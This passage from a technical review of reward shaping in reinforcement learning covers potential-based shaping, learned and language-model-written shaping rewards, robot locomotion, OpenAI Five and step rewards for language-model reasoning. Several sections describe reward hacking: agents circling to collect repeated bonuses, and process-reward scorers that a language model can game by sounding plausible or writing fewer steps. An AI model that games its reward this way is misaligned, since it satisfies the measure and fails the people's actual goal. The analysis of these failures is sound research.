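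A direct test would use increasingly large versions of a task and construct the potential the same way in each, because small versions can hide problems. At γ = 0.95, for example, a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 gives shaping rewards with the correct signs in a grid of up to 11 by 11 cells, but in a larger grid it discourages useful steps near the goal.

The number of runs matters most when shaping sometimes fails outright, as it did in the grids with a penalty for every step. If two runs out of five fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere between about 5% and 85%. A designer can't predict from the average of the five whether the next run will be fast.

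The comparisons also don't count the experience used for tuning. In the four-room maze, Okudo and Yamada tried five values of η, and each training run lasted 1,000 episodes, while the tuned method saved 18 episodes per run. The search would save experience overall only if its result carried over to other tasks. In both navigation tasks the best η was a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal, which hints that it might.

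## Experiments with shaping rewards that are learned or written by a program

Most hand-written potentials measure distance to a goal or count subgoals, but many tasks have no such obvious measure. In Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, each state is a list of 59 numbers describing the arm and the objects around it. To write a shaping reward for opening the microwave, a designer has to work out which of these numbers matter and how much. Researchers have therefore tried having a program supply F, using the learner's own value estimates, a description of the task's stages, a model that compares images, or a language model that writes reward code.

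Many of these experiments use learners other than Q-learning, but F still acts as an extra part of the reward that the learner receives.

### A rough value table as the potential

The ideal potential is V*, the best return available from each state, and a Q-learner is already estimating it. In *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2010) used a quick, rough estimate of these values to guide a slower, more precise one. They divided a continuous state space into small cells for the Q-values of a Sarsa learner, and into larger blocks for a second table, V, with one value per block. Whenever the learner moved from block z to another block z′, or received a reward, the program moved V(z) towards that reward plus the discounted value of z′. It used V as the potential, so the shaping reward was F = γV(z′) − V(z).

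The rough table fills in sooner because it has fewer entries. In a corridor of 100 cells grouped into blocks of ten, the goal's value has to spread back through ten blocks instead of 99 cells. The blocks can be crude, because the learner still chooses its actions from the fine table.

Invariance holds only approximately while V is changing. The program adds V(z) when the learner arrives in the block, then updates V(z) as the learner leaves and subtracts the new value. The proof for changing potentials requires the added and subtracted values to match, which they do once V settles.

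### Bootstrapped shaping

In 2025, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, did without the second table. Their potential is the learner's current estimate of the state's value, multiplied by a constant η that the designer chooses:

Φ(s) = η max Q(s,a)

This takes one changed line of code and no extra experience. For a learner with a table, they proved convergence if

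−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The condition on η ensures that each round of updates shrinks errors. With this potential, the new estimate for an action contains −η max Q(s,a) and γ(1 + η) max Q(s′,a′). If two tables differ by at most 1 in every entry, they can differ by up to |η| + γ(1 + η) after a full update of both. This bound is below 1 exactly when η lies in the stated range, and repeated updates then bring any two tables together. In the limit, the potential is η/(1 + η) times V*. It shifts all Q-values in a state by the same amount, so the best actions stay the same.

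The range is narrow. With γ = 0.9, η has to be below 0.053, and with γ = 0.99, below about 0.005. Adamczyk and colleagues tested values from 0.5 to 10 on Atari games. Even η = 0.5 meets the condition only if γ is below one third, far lower than designers normally use, so the proof doesn't cover these experiments.

Learning can still succeed outside the range, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Adamczyk and colleagues show that, for a simpler learner that estimates only the values of states, bootstrapped shaping has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by 1 + η. With η = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, the result is an ordinary learner with a learning rate of 0.3 and a third of the reward, which is stable. Some of the speed-up could therefore come from larger steps rather than better information. Adamczyk and colleagues note that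 the updates in their Atari experiments are more complicated than this.

They trained a neural-network learner on 40 games for 10 million steps each, with five runs for every setting, and report that shaping sped up training. In one comparison, they compare the best of six non-zero values of η in each game with the single unshaped setting. This heavily favours shaping, because even if η made no difference, the best of six would beat the baseline in about 34 of the 40 games by luck. Their aggregate results, which use the same η for every game, are better evidence, and in these an η of about 2 did best.

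Neither method helps the agent find a first reward, because F is zero everywhere if all the value estimates start at zero.

### Automata that track progress

A description of the task can guide the agent earlier. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward machine, an automaton that tracks which stages of a task the agent has completed and gives the rewards. In one task, an agent in a 12 by 9 grid has to visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent's position doesn't show whether it already has the coffee, so the automaton tracks that.

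The potential of an automaton state u is the total number of states minus the smallest number of transitions from u to success. In the paper's worked example, the automaton has four states: the start, having the coffee, success and failure. The potential unexpectedly stays the same when the agent gets the coffee, because the automaton also has a direct transition from the start to success, for the event that coffee and office appear at once. The agent can never take this transition, since the office and the coffee machines are in different cells, but it puts the start one transition from success, like the coffee state, so both have a potential of 3. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward for getting the coffee is 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3, the same as for a step that achieves nothing. Without the direct transition, the start would have a potential of 2 and the shaping reward for getting the coffee would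 be 0.7.

Most work on reward machines assumes that the program detects every event correctly. Parac and colleagues allow for errors. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, both when the agent is at a machine and when it isn't. Only two of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so when the sensor signals one, there is a 65% chance that the agent is there. Their method, Prob-IRM, keeps a probability for each automaton state and uses the average of the states' potentials, weighted by these probabilities. It also feeds the probabilities to PPO, a popular method that adjusts a neural-network policy directly.

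Prob-IRM also learns the automaton. It collects records of episodes and passes them to a program that searches for a simple set of logical rules to explain them. It relearns the automaton when the automaton's predictions of new episodes' outcomes are too inaccurate. The method assumes that the agent always knows whether an episode ended in success or failure.

Invariance gives less protection here than usual, because the base reward also comes from the learned automaton. If the automaton leaves out a stage, potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the wrong task. The formula also gives success a potential of 4 and failure an extremely negative one, whereas the theorem requires both to be zero at the end of an episode. Without a correction, a small risk of failure could outweigh everything else in the agent's return.

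Across different levels of noise, Prob-IRM did about as well as methods that had a hand-written automaton, so learning the automaton saved design work. Prob-IRM also did better than a version of PPO that has a memory but no automaton. That comparison measures the combined effect of the automaton and the shaping, so it doesn't show how much F contributed.

### A model that compares images

An automaton needs detectors for events such as "has coffee". *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) requires only a sentence such as "Open a drawer" and pictures of the scene. It creates the shaping reward from these with the help of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input.

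Every 4,000 steps, the program picks 20 random pairs of images from the learner's experience. For each pair, the model describes what the images have in common and how they differ with respect to the goal, then answers which image is closer to the goal. A separate neural network learns to score each image, so that the more the first image's score exceeds the second's, the higher the probability that the model picks the first. The program maps the score to between 0 and 0.9, below the goal's reward of 1, and uses it as Φ.

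To preserve invariance, the program recomputes F for all the stored transitions whenever the scores change, and gives terminal states a potential of zero.

Müller and Kudenko ran experiments on four tasks from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects on a table, and three from Franka Kitchen. They trained an agent five times on each task with SAC, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, is meant for tasks with no environment reward, so it uses the learned scores as the whole reward. For a fair comparison, they added the environment reward to those scores. They measured the return from the environment reward alone.

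| Task | Correct labels | Scores as a potential | Scores as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 59% | Faster than no shaping | Poor policies |
| Open window | 55% | Faster | About as fast |
| Open drawer | 48% | Slightly faster | Could fall below no shaping |
| Open door | 49% | Slightly faster | Could fall below no shaping |
| Open microwave | 75% | Faster | About as fast |
| Turn on burner | 70% | Faster | Poor policies |
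| Flip light switch | 60% | Faster | Poor policies |

Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time, so the labels for the drawer and the door carried almost no information. In Meta-World, the model chose the second image in at least 80% of comparisons, regardless of their order. Müller and Kudenko used small models that fit on a single graphics card, with 16 billion parameters for Meta-World and 8 billion for the kitchen. They argue that shaping can tolerate the errors of such models, because a wrong potential slows learning but doesn't change the best policy.

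The difference between the two right-hand columns supports this argument. In several tasks, the same kind of labels did harm when used as a reward but helped when used as a potential. However, an environment with more accurate labels doesn't necessarily benefit more. The kitchen labels were the most accurate, yet learning was slower and less reliable there than in the button and window tasks, probably because the kitchen tasks are harder. The accuracy test also used images from expert runs, whereas during training the model has to compare images of mistakes made by an agent that is still learning, which may be harder to rank.

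Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program that gave correct labels a fixed percentage of the time, and trained learners on the door task 20 times at each accuracy level. Clear gains began at 60% accuracy. When most labels were wrong, learning was slower at first than without shaping, as expected when the potential rises in the wrong direction. But even learners with entirely wrong labels eventually did better than the unshaped ones.

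This strange result casts some doubt on the main comparison. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any shaping reward may encourage exploration, even in the wrong direction. Another possible cause is memory size, since according to their list of settings, the learners with image scores stored 200,000 transitions and the unshaped learners stored 1,000,000. Some of the advantage over no shaping may therefore not come from what the model recognised in the images.

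### Reward code from a language model

A language model can also write the reward as a program. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, a description of each task and asked it for a Python function that returns the reward at every step. The function receives the agent's observation, its action, the environment reward and facts such as what the agent is carrying. It can also store information during an episode, for example to give a bonus only once. PPO then trains the agent with this reward.

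Most of their tasks come from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds where the agent sees only nearby cells. In DoorKey, it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward is sparse, but the task has clear stages, which should suit a language model.

#### Why the code can change the task

A typical generated function adds 0.2 to the reward when the agent picks up the key. A potential of 0.2 for holding the key would add almost the same bonus, then subtract 0.002 on each later step (with γ = 0.99) and 0.2 when the episode ends. After discounting, the bonus and the subtractions cancel. The generated function never subtracts its bonus, so policy invariance is not guaranteed.

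In DoorKey this does little harm, because the agent needs the key anyway. But suppose the key were optional and fetching it took four extra steps. Delaying a goal reward of 1 by four steps would lower the return by about 0.04, while the bonus would add nearly 0.2. The best policy would then fetch the key even though the agent didn't need it.

Bonuses that repeat are more dangerous. One function for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of these rewards over endless steps is 2, twice a goal reward of 1. The agent learned to walk in circles and finished the task only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other common failure was misunderstanding the interface, such as using the wrong number for an action. More rarely, the bonuses seemed too small to have an effect.

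#### The repair loop

To catch these failures, the program first trains an agent for 500 episodes with the new function. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of possible reward hacking. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model then receives its old code, the results, any warnings and a list of common mistakes, and writes a new version. After three revisions, or sooner if the agent succeeds 95% of the time, a new agent trains from scratch for 3,000 episodes.

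In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave bonuses for the key and the door, but also gave 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. The test agent succeeded 29% of the time. The next version removed the repeated bonus and rewarded the agent for reaching new parts of the grid, which raised success to 67%. Another revision raised it to 78%, and the agent trained with the final version reached 99%.

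The average success rates over ten runs were as follows:

| Task | No shaping | First version | After repair | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

In DoorKey, the first version's success rate depended far more on which function was generated than on the random seed used in training. The standard deviation was about 47 percentage points when each run used a different generated function, but only 0.3 points when the runs used one function with different seeds.

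The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7% is uncertain because Wang and colleagues got lower averages when they ran the standard version of their method on this task in several other tests. Those averages, each from three to five runs, ranged from 35% to 71%.

#### How much the diagnosis helps

The repaired functions benefited from several attempts and extra written advice, and Wang and colleagues tried to separate these effects. When the language model received only the numerical results and a request to do better, the success rate was 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. When it also received the list of common mistakes, but no warning about its own function, the rates rose to 87.6% and 70.7%. The full method scored higher still, but by margins small enough to be due to chance.

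If a list of mistakes is most of the help, the language model could have it from the start. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a fuller prompt, with the complete interface and the same advice, and compared the first version with the repaired one for three language models:

| Language model | DoorKey, first → repaired | KeyCorridor, first → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2% → 94.6% | 52.1% → 46.5% |
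| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% → 99.9% | 84.2% → 99.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5% → 99.6% | 62.7% → 77.9% |

None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only ten runs and such variable results, the test could easily miss a real benefit. But a simpler procedure did at least as well with Haiku, averaging 98.4% in DoorKey and 61.7% in KeyCorridor. It wrote two functions, picked the better one and revised it twice without any warnings. The evidence supports clear instructions and a choice among several functions more strongly than it supports automatic diagnosis.

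The warnings can also do harm. In a test with only three runs, removing the reward-hacking warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. The problem was worse in two simulated running and hopping tasks, where the agent earns reward for moving forward and has no final goal. The program recorded a success rate of zero every time and flagged the high rewards as hacking, so the language model deleted useful parts of its code. A new rule based on whether returns were rising stopped these false alarms but did not reliably improve results.

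### Shaping and robustness to a wrong reward

The potential-based form can also help when the designer doubts the environment reward. In reward-robust learning, a program trains a policy to do well under the worst reward in a set of plausible ones, usually all those within some distance of a base reward. A second program, the adversary, searches the set for that reward. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many rewards in such a set differ only by a potential-based term. Rewards that differ only this way rank all policies in the same order, so the adversary wastes computation moving between them. Liu and colleagues keep only one reward from each such group, and they add no shaping reward to guide exploration.

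They prove that the smaller set has the same worst-case return if the starting state's potential is set to zero. In ordinary shaping, where there is only one reward, a different starting potential is harmless because it adds the same constant to every policy's return. But here the adversary compares returns under different rewards, so the constant can change its choice.

In a variant of their toy example, an agent chooses once between two actions that lead to the same place, and each can give a reward from 0 to 1. Both have a worst case of 0, so neither is safer. If we subtract the second action's reward from both rewards in each possible pair, the second action always gives 0 and the first gives between −1 and 1. The second action then looks safer, although the difference between the two rewards hasn't changed.

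Liu and colleagues report that their method learned faster and earned higher returns than other robust methods on several benchmarks, and that its performance fell less when they altered the rewards. The method protects against errors within the chosen set. If generated code rewards entirely the wrong behaviour, the intended reward may lie far outside that set, where the training gives no guarantee.

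### What the designer pays instead

Each of these methods replaces the work of writing a potential with other costs:

| Source of F | Model calls | Extra training or computation | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's own values | None | Little per run, but η needs tuning | Estimates start out empty |
| Learned automaton | None | Repeated search for logical rules | Sensors and missing stages |
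| Image comparisons | About 5,000 per run | Training a network to score images | Wrong or biased labels |
| Generated code | 1 to 4 accepted versions per run | Up to 1,500 test episodes | Code that rewards the wrong behaviour |

The figure for image comparisons comes from comparing 20 pairs every 4,000 steps over a million steps. Fewer pairs might be enough, since Müller and Kudenko found little difference between 10, 20 and 40 pairs at a time, although 5 was too few. Using these comparisons to reduce training makes sense if experience comes from a physical robot and is expensive. In a fast simulator, running the vision-language model could cost more than the training it saves.

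Generating code takes so few calls to a language model that their price hardly matters. Wang and colleagues estimate that the 466 attempted calls in their comparison of three models cost $9.49, or about two cents each. The test episodes matter more, because they increase the learner's total experience by up to half. This extra experience doesn't explain the gains in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where unshaped learners with the same total of 4,500 episodes reached only 4.7% and 12.9%. In the hopping task, however, training for longer on the unchanged reward worked better than the original repair method, with a return of 882 compared with 525 for the same total experience.

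A wrong image label makes the potential less useful, but an error in generated code or a learned automaton can change the task, so someone has to check the trained agent against the original goal.

### Tasks that hand-written shaping did not solve

KeyCorridor gives the strongest evidence that a program can write a better shaping function than a person. The hand-written function reached 29.2%, while Claude Opus 5's reached 84.2% on the first attempt with the fuller prompt and 99.9% after repair. Even the weakest repeat with Haiku, at 35%, was slightly above the hand-written result. But this is a comparison with only one hand-written function. Its authors had tuned the sizes of its bonuses, though another person might have chosen better things to reward.

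In the button task, the learner reached the best policy faster with Müller and Kudenko's learned potential than with a reward written by people who had extra information about the scene. The hand-written reward was not potential-based, and Müller and Kudenko suggest that it could have led the learner to a worse policy. A hand-written potential might have avoided this problem, so the result doesn't show that hand-written shaping can't work on this task.

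The results on the harder MiniGrid tasks don't show that the benefit extends beyond the easier ones. In one task, the agent has to move a ball out of the way before it can use a key and a door to get a box. The best method, the hand-written function, succeeded 0.8% of the time. In another, the agent has to cross six rooms, and the best success rate was 0.5%. Claude Haiku could name the stages of such tasks and attach a bonus to each, but the agent still had to reach a stage by exploring before it could collect the bonus.

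## Evidence from robots, large game-playing systems and language models

Most large reinforcement learning systems for robots, games and language models use policy-gradient methods instead of Q-learning. These methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse. Results from these systems are evidence about added rewards in general, but only indirect evidence about the Q-learning update.

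The difference matters most for potential-based shaping. Policy-gradient methods use the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state. Shaping lowers both numbers by Φ(s), so the advantage stays the same, and a learner that knew the advantages exactly would gain nothing from a potential. In practice, a second network, the critic, estimates the values, and a good potential gives it a better starting point, much as it does for a Q-table. An added reward that isn't potential-based changes the advantages, so it can move the policy further, for better or worse.

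### Potentials on a humanoid robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of added reward on the same simulated humanoid, trained to run and turn at commanded speeds. Its arms stayed fixed, so the policy controlled ten leg joints. Each run used PPO, a policy-gradient method, with 4,096 copies of the robot in parallel, and took about half an hour.

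The environment reward gave up to 10 at every step for matching the commanded speed and up to 5 for matching the turning rate, with penalties for jerky movement, high torque and falling. Jeon and colleagues trained one set of policies on this reward alone. For a second set, they added direct rewards for an upright torso, a body height of 0.6 metres, and symmetrical legs that point straight ahead. For a third, they used the same three measures as potentials, so the robot was rewarded for improving its posture and penalized for letting it get worse, rather than rewarded for being in a good posture.

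Jeon and colleagues ran each version ten times and compared them by environment reward alone. All three reached similar performance within 1,000 training iterations. The robots with potentials learned slightly faster and ended with slightly higher reward, a gain that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. Their variance between runs was about half that of the other versions, but with only ten runs of each, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

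A large gain in speed was unlikely in this task. The researchers had already tuned the weights of the environment reward until the robot ran reasonably well without shaping. That reward also gave feedback at every step, so the robot never had to search blindly for a first reward, which is what makes learning slow in a long corridor. The benchmark therefore tests whether potentials help with a complicated body, but provides little evidence about sparse rewards.

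Both kinds of shaping improved the way the robots ran. Without shaping, the robots learned to turn their legs inward, probably because this kept them from falling early in training, and they continued to do so even though it often made them fail in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping corrected this. Robots trained with direct rewards held their bodies at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while those trained with potentials settled at 0.639 metres and earned more environment reward.

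The clearest advantage of potentials was their tolerance of badly chosen weights. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one posture term at a time, from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. The potentials worked over most of this range, but large direct rewards improved posture at the expense of running. The reward for staying upright was the most harmful, since a running body naturally leans and sways. At ten times its tuned weight, it added as much as 50 per step, compared with 10 for running at the right speed.

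The potentials in this test did not quite have the form that guarantees policy invariance. The discounted form made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward while the learner kept its discount factor of 0.99. With discounting, a robot that holds a perfect posture with a potential of 1 receives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 at every step, a small penalty for doing the right thing. The undiscounted form removes this penalty, at a price that a line of algebra makes visible:

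Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

If the program handles the ends of episodes correctly, the part in brackets cannot change the best policy. The remaining term is a direct reward at a hundredth of the weight. Even at ten times the tuned weight, it adds at most 0.1 per step for an upright torso, compared with 50 for the direct reward. That probably explains much of the tolerance, and it suggests that giving up the exact guarantee did little harm here.

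### A runner trained from video

Malysheva and colleagues, who built potentials from videos of running, found a much larger gain. They used DDPG, whose critic estimates Q-values, so it is closer to Q-learning than PPO is. Their baseline was a strong runner trained without shaping, built from techniques used by the top ten entries in a 2017 competition. After 12 hours of training, the shaped runner was twice as fast as the baseline, and it was still much faster after 24 hours. They repeated each experiment five times.

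The environment reward here was also dense, since each step added reward for distance covered and subtracted some for muscle strain. The content of the potentials may explain the difference from the humanoid benchmark. A potential based on staying upright at a certain height gives little information about how to run, whereas the video supplied a sequence of knee and foot positions for a whole stride.

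Some of the gain may come from choosing the best of several versions of the shaping reward. Malysheva and colleagues tried videos of a person, a cartoon character and a computer-game character, then three formulas for the potential, and kept the best of each after comparing learning curves on the same task. However, they also tuned the baseline by comparing five network designs.

They then tested whether a poor demonstration would hold the learner back, using the limb positions of a baseline runner that had trained for only 12 hours. After 12 hours, a new learner with a potential based on these positions was only about as fast as an unshaped learner. After 20 hours it ran more than twice as fast as its source, so it was doing more than imitating. The weak demonstration did little harm and gave no clear benefit, which fits the view that the human video helped because of what it showed.

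### Robot locomotion in 2025 and 2026

Recent locomotion work relies mainly on direct rewards, often many of them. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) say that rewards for humanoids usually have more than 20 terms and argue that so many are hard to tune. They used fewer than ten. These terms rewarded the robots for following the commanded speed, lifting their feet to a suitable height and not falling, and penalized extreme joint positions, crossed feet, a tilted torso and abrupt changes of action.

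With these rewards, two simulated humanoids learned to walk over rough ground while being pushed, after 15 minutes of training on one graphics card. The policies then worked on real robots. The two learning methods, FastSAC and FastTD3, estimate Q-values with neural networks and reuse stored transitions, so they are closer to Q-learning than is usual for systems of this size.

Seo and colleagues increased the penalties as the robot managed to stay up for longer, so it could learn to walk first and to walk smoothly later. The designer gradually adds requirements, whereas in Skinner's shaping the trainer withdraws early rewards. The experiments compare learning methods and settings under this reward. They show that a robot can learn without most of the customary 20 reward terms, but they don't measure how much each remaining term contributes.

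Other recent rewards specify the gait in more detail. *FORGE* (2026) uses one group of terms for when each foot should touch the ground and another for body height, posture and the path of the hands. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a penalty for tilted feet, so that a remotely operated robot adjusts its stance when its centre of mass shifts. These terms describe how the designer wants the robot to move, so they define part of the goal as well as helping the robot reach it.

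Hidaka, Chen and Kawaharazuka (2026), in *Learning a Whole-Body Pivot-Walking Gait for Heavy-Box Transport with a Humanoid*, changed the goal on purpose. They wanted a humanoid to move a 14.9 kg box the way people move a heavy wardrobe, by tilting it onto one bottom corner, swinging it forward, and repeating this on the other corner. The basic reward at every step was based on how far the box had moved. The robot didn't learn the pivoting movement in any of six training attempts, with boxes from 8 to 24 kg. In five, it dragged the tilted box at most 0.33 metres in 20 seconds, and in the sixth it kept toppling the box.

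The researchers then added rewards for tilting the box by 12 to 30 degrees and for turning it left and right in a set rhythm. To test these rewards, they trained two copies of the same partly trained policy for 6,000 updates, one with the new rewards and one without. The copy with the new rewards learned to swing the box about 11 times per episode, although it still failed often, and the other never learned to swing it. The comparison was well matched but used only one random seed. After further training with gradually heavier boxes, the robot moved the 14.9 kg box 4.12 metres in 20 seconds, and two more seeds gave similar results.

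The added rewards also helped keep the robot using the gait after it had discovered it. With a 24 kg box, the robot slipped back towards dragging when Hidaka and colleagues cut the weights of these rewards below half, even though swinging moved the box more than twice as far. They had tied the rhythm to the box's progress, so the target angle stayed constant when the box was stationary, and the robot could have earned the full rhythm reward by holding the box still. To prevent this, they multiplied that reward by the box's forward speed.

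On the real robot, a version of the policy that couldn't sense the box moved it more than a metre in all five trials. Every trial ended when the robot tilted too far and triggered its safety stop.

### OpenAI Five

Robot tasks usually give feedback at every step, but in the video game Dota 2 the result that matters comes about 45 minutes after the start. Two teams of five characters try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each character makes about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions. OpenAI considered Q-learning early on, but proximal policy optimization (PPO) was the first method to show progress.

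The team wrote a list of rewards at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game, and made only small changes afterwards. It included the following:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 | Each hero on the team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gains it |
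| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero that gains it |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero that makes the kill |

A kill carries a penalty, but it also brings enough gold and experience to keep the total reward positive. To make the game zero-sum, the program subtracted the enemies' average reward from each hero's reward.

The added rewards also faded during each game. Heroes grow much stronger over time, so late events would otherwise have dominated training. The program multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After 30 minutes the factor was 0.6³ = 0.216, so destroying a barracks earned about 1.3, compared with 5 for winning. The fade restarted with each new game, so the added rewards did not disappear as training went on.

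A third adjustment, team spirit, did change over training. If ρ is a hero's own reward and τ is the team spirit, then the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τ × (the team's average reward)

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. Berner and colleagues began at 0.3 so that each hero could easily learn from the effects of its own actions, and later raised τ to 1 because the final goal is the team's success.

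They modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but state that its guarantee does not apply. The reward for a hero's health resembles a potential, since healing restores the reward lost through damage. The reward for gold does not, because it is never subtracted later, even at the end of the game, so in principle a team could gain by prolonging a game to collect more gold.

Berner and colleagues tested how much the added rewards mattered by running a smaller experiment with a reward only for winning or losing. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on game results, in which a 10-point lead means winning about 85% of games. Random play rates 0, a bot with hand-written rules about 100, and the version that beat the champions 254. The learner without added rewards reached 155, which surprised the researchers, but it needed far more experience than the shaped learner.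 It played the end of the game better than the beginning, as one would expect if value spreads backwards from the result.

The two learners also looked different distances ahead, with a horizon of 180 seconds for the shaped one and an hour for the other. With the shorter horizon, a win 45 minutes away would count for about three ten-millionths of its value, so a learner rewarded only for winning could hardly have learned from it. The same win counts for 47% with the hour-long horizon. Lengthening the horizon was sensible, but the experiment measures the combined effect of doing that and removing the shaping rewards. The comparison also illustrates one way shaping helps with long tasks, by giving a learner that looks only a few minutes ahead something useful to aim for. Laud and DeJong's simulated walker likewise learned faster when feedback came sooner.

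The experiment gives good evidence that the added rewards reduced the experience the learner needed, and that the learner could become fairly strong without them. It doesn't show whether a learner rewarded only for winning could have reached the champions' level, because the full system trained for ten months with many times more hardware.

### Systems rewarded for the result alone

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, reached superhuman strength without intermediate rewards. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and its only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

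Such a reward is delayed but not rare. When a program plays itself, one side wins every decisive game, so even a beginner gets examples of success, whereas a learner in a long corridor may wait millions of steps for its first. The Dota 2 learner that was rewarded only for winning also got such examples, because it trained mainly against itself. AlphaZero could also use the exact rules of the game to search through possible continuations before each move. Its games were also shorter than Dota 2 games. Berner and colleagues give typical lengths of 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go.

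Language models can learn to reason without intermediate rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems in several steps. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first version, R1-Zero, earned rewards for following the required format and for a correct final result, which a program checked by matching the answer or running the code. It received no reward for individual reasoning steps.

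The DeepSeek researchers had tried step rewards early in the project but gave up on process reward models, which are networks that score each step of a solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises their reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned scorer also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in the researchers' words, and has to be retrained as the language model changes. These reasons come from failed attempts, which are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

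The researchers still gave R1 an added reward for keeping to one language, because its predecessor had mixed languages in its reasoning. This reward slightly lowered R1's performance but made its reasoning easier to read. The researchers accepted a small change of goal to get a model that people would prefer.

R1 was trained with a policy-gradient method called GRPO, in which learning from results alone depends on the model being right often enough at the start. The program samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, all the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. In a group of four answers, the chance that all are wrong is 81% for a model that is right 5% of the time, but only 6% for one that is right 50% of the time.

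Ordinary training on text had already given DeepSeek's model enough skill to answer some questions correctly. That skill led to its first successes, as a shaping reward does for the learner in the corridor. R1 is therefore evidence that a learner with a strong start may not need step rewards, but not that a learner starting from nothing could manage without them.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

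Researchers have continued to work on step rewards because a single score for a long solution doesn't show which steps deserve credit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one common form, in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of the estimated probability that it is correct. This reward is negative unless the estimate is 1. If each step has an estimated probability of 0.9, a ten-step solution receives a total of −1.05 and a four-step solution receives −0.42. A model trained on this reward alone could therefore increase its total by writing fewer steps, even if the answer didn't improve.

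The scorer can also be wrong. The textbook warns that rewarding plausible steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process reward models can give high scores to fluent solutions with wrong answers. Its method adjusts the process scores according to the outcome, then adds them to the outcome reward, so the learner still gets a signal when all its answers to a question are wrong.

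*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes methods that come much closer to potential-based shaping. They estimate the probability of eventually succeeding from a partial solution. If this probability is used as the potential, a step that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 would earn a reward of 0.3. This potential plays the same role as the ideal potential V*, but it measures the current model's chance of success rather than a perfect model's.

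To estimate this potential directly, a program completes the same partial solution many times and counts the successes. This is easy with text, because the program can restart from any sentence, but usually impossible with a real robot, because nobody can return it to exactly the same point in a movement. Learning step scores from final results avoids these repeated attempts, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such scores often fail to locate the faulty step.

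Formal mathematics removes one of these difficulties, because a program can check each step exactly. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained language models to write proofs for Lean, a proof assistant. A Lean proof is a sequence of instructions, called tactics, that each change what remains to be proved. If the proof is wrong, Lean reports where the errors are.

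If the whole proof succeeds, each tactic scores 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with that error and all later ones score −0.1. The program subtracts the theorem's success rate across attempts from each score, then adds the result to the outcome signal at the tactic's first word or symbol. That word or symbol is usually the tactic's name, which largely decides how the proof continues.

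Kim and Yun compared this method with training on outcomes alone, using two starting models and two sets of problems. The percentages of problems solved within 64 attempts were as follows:

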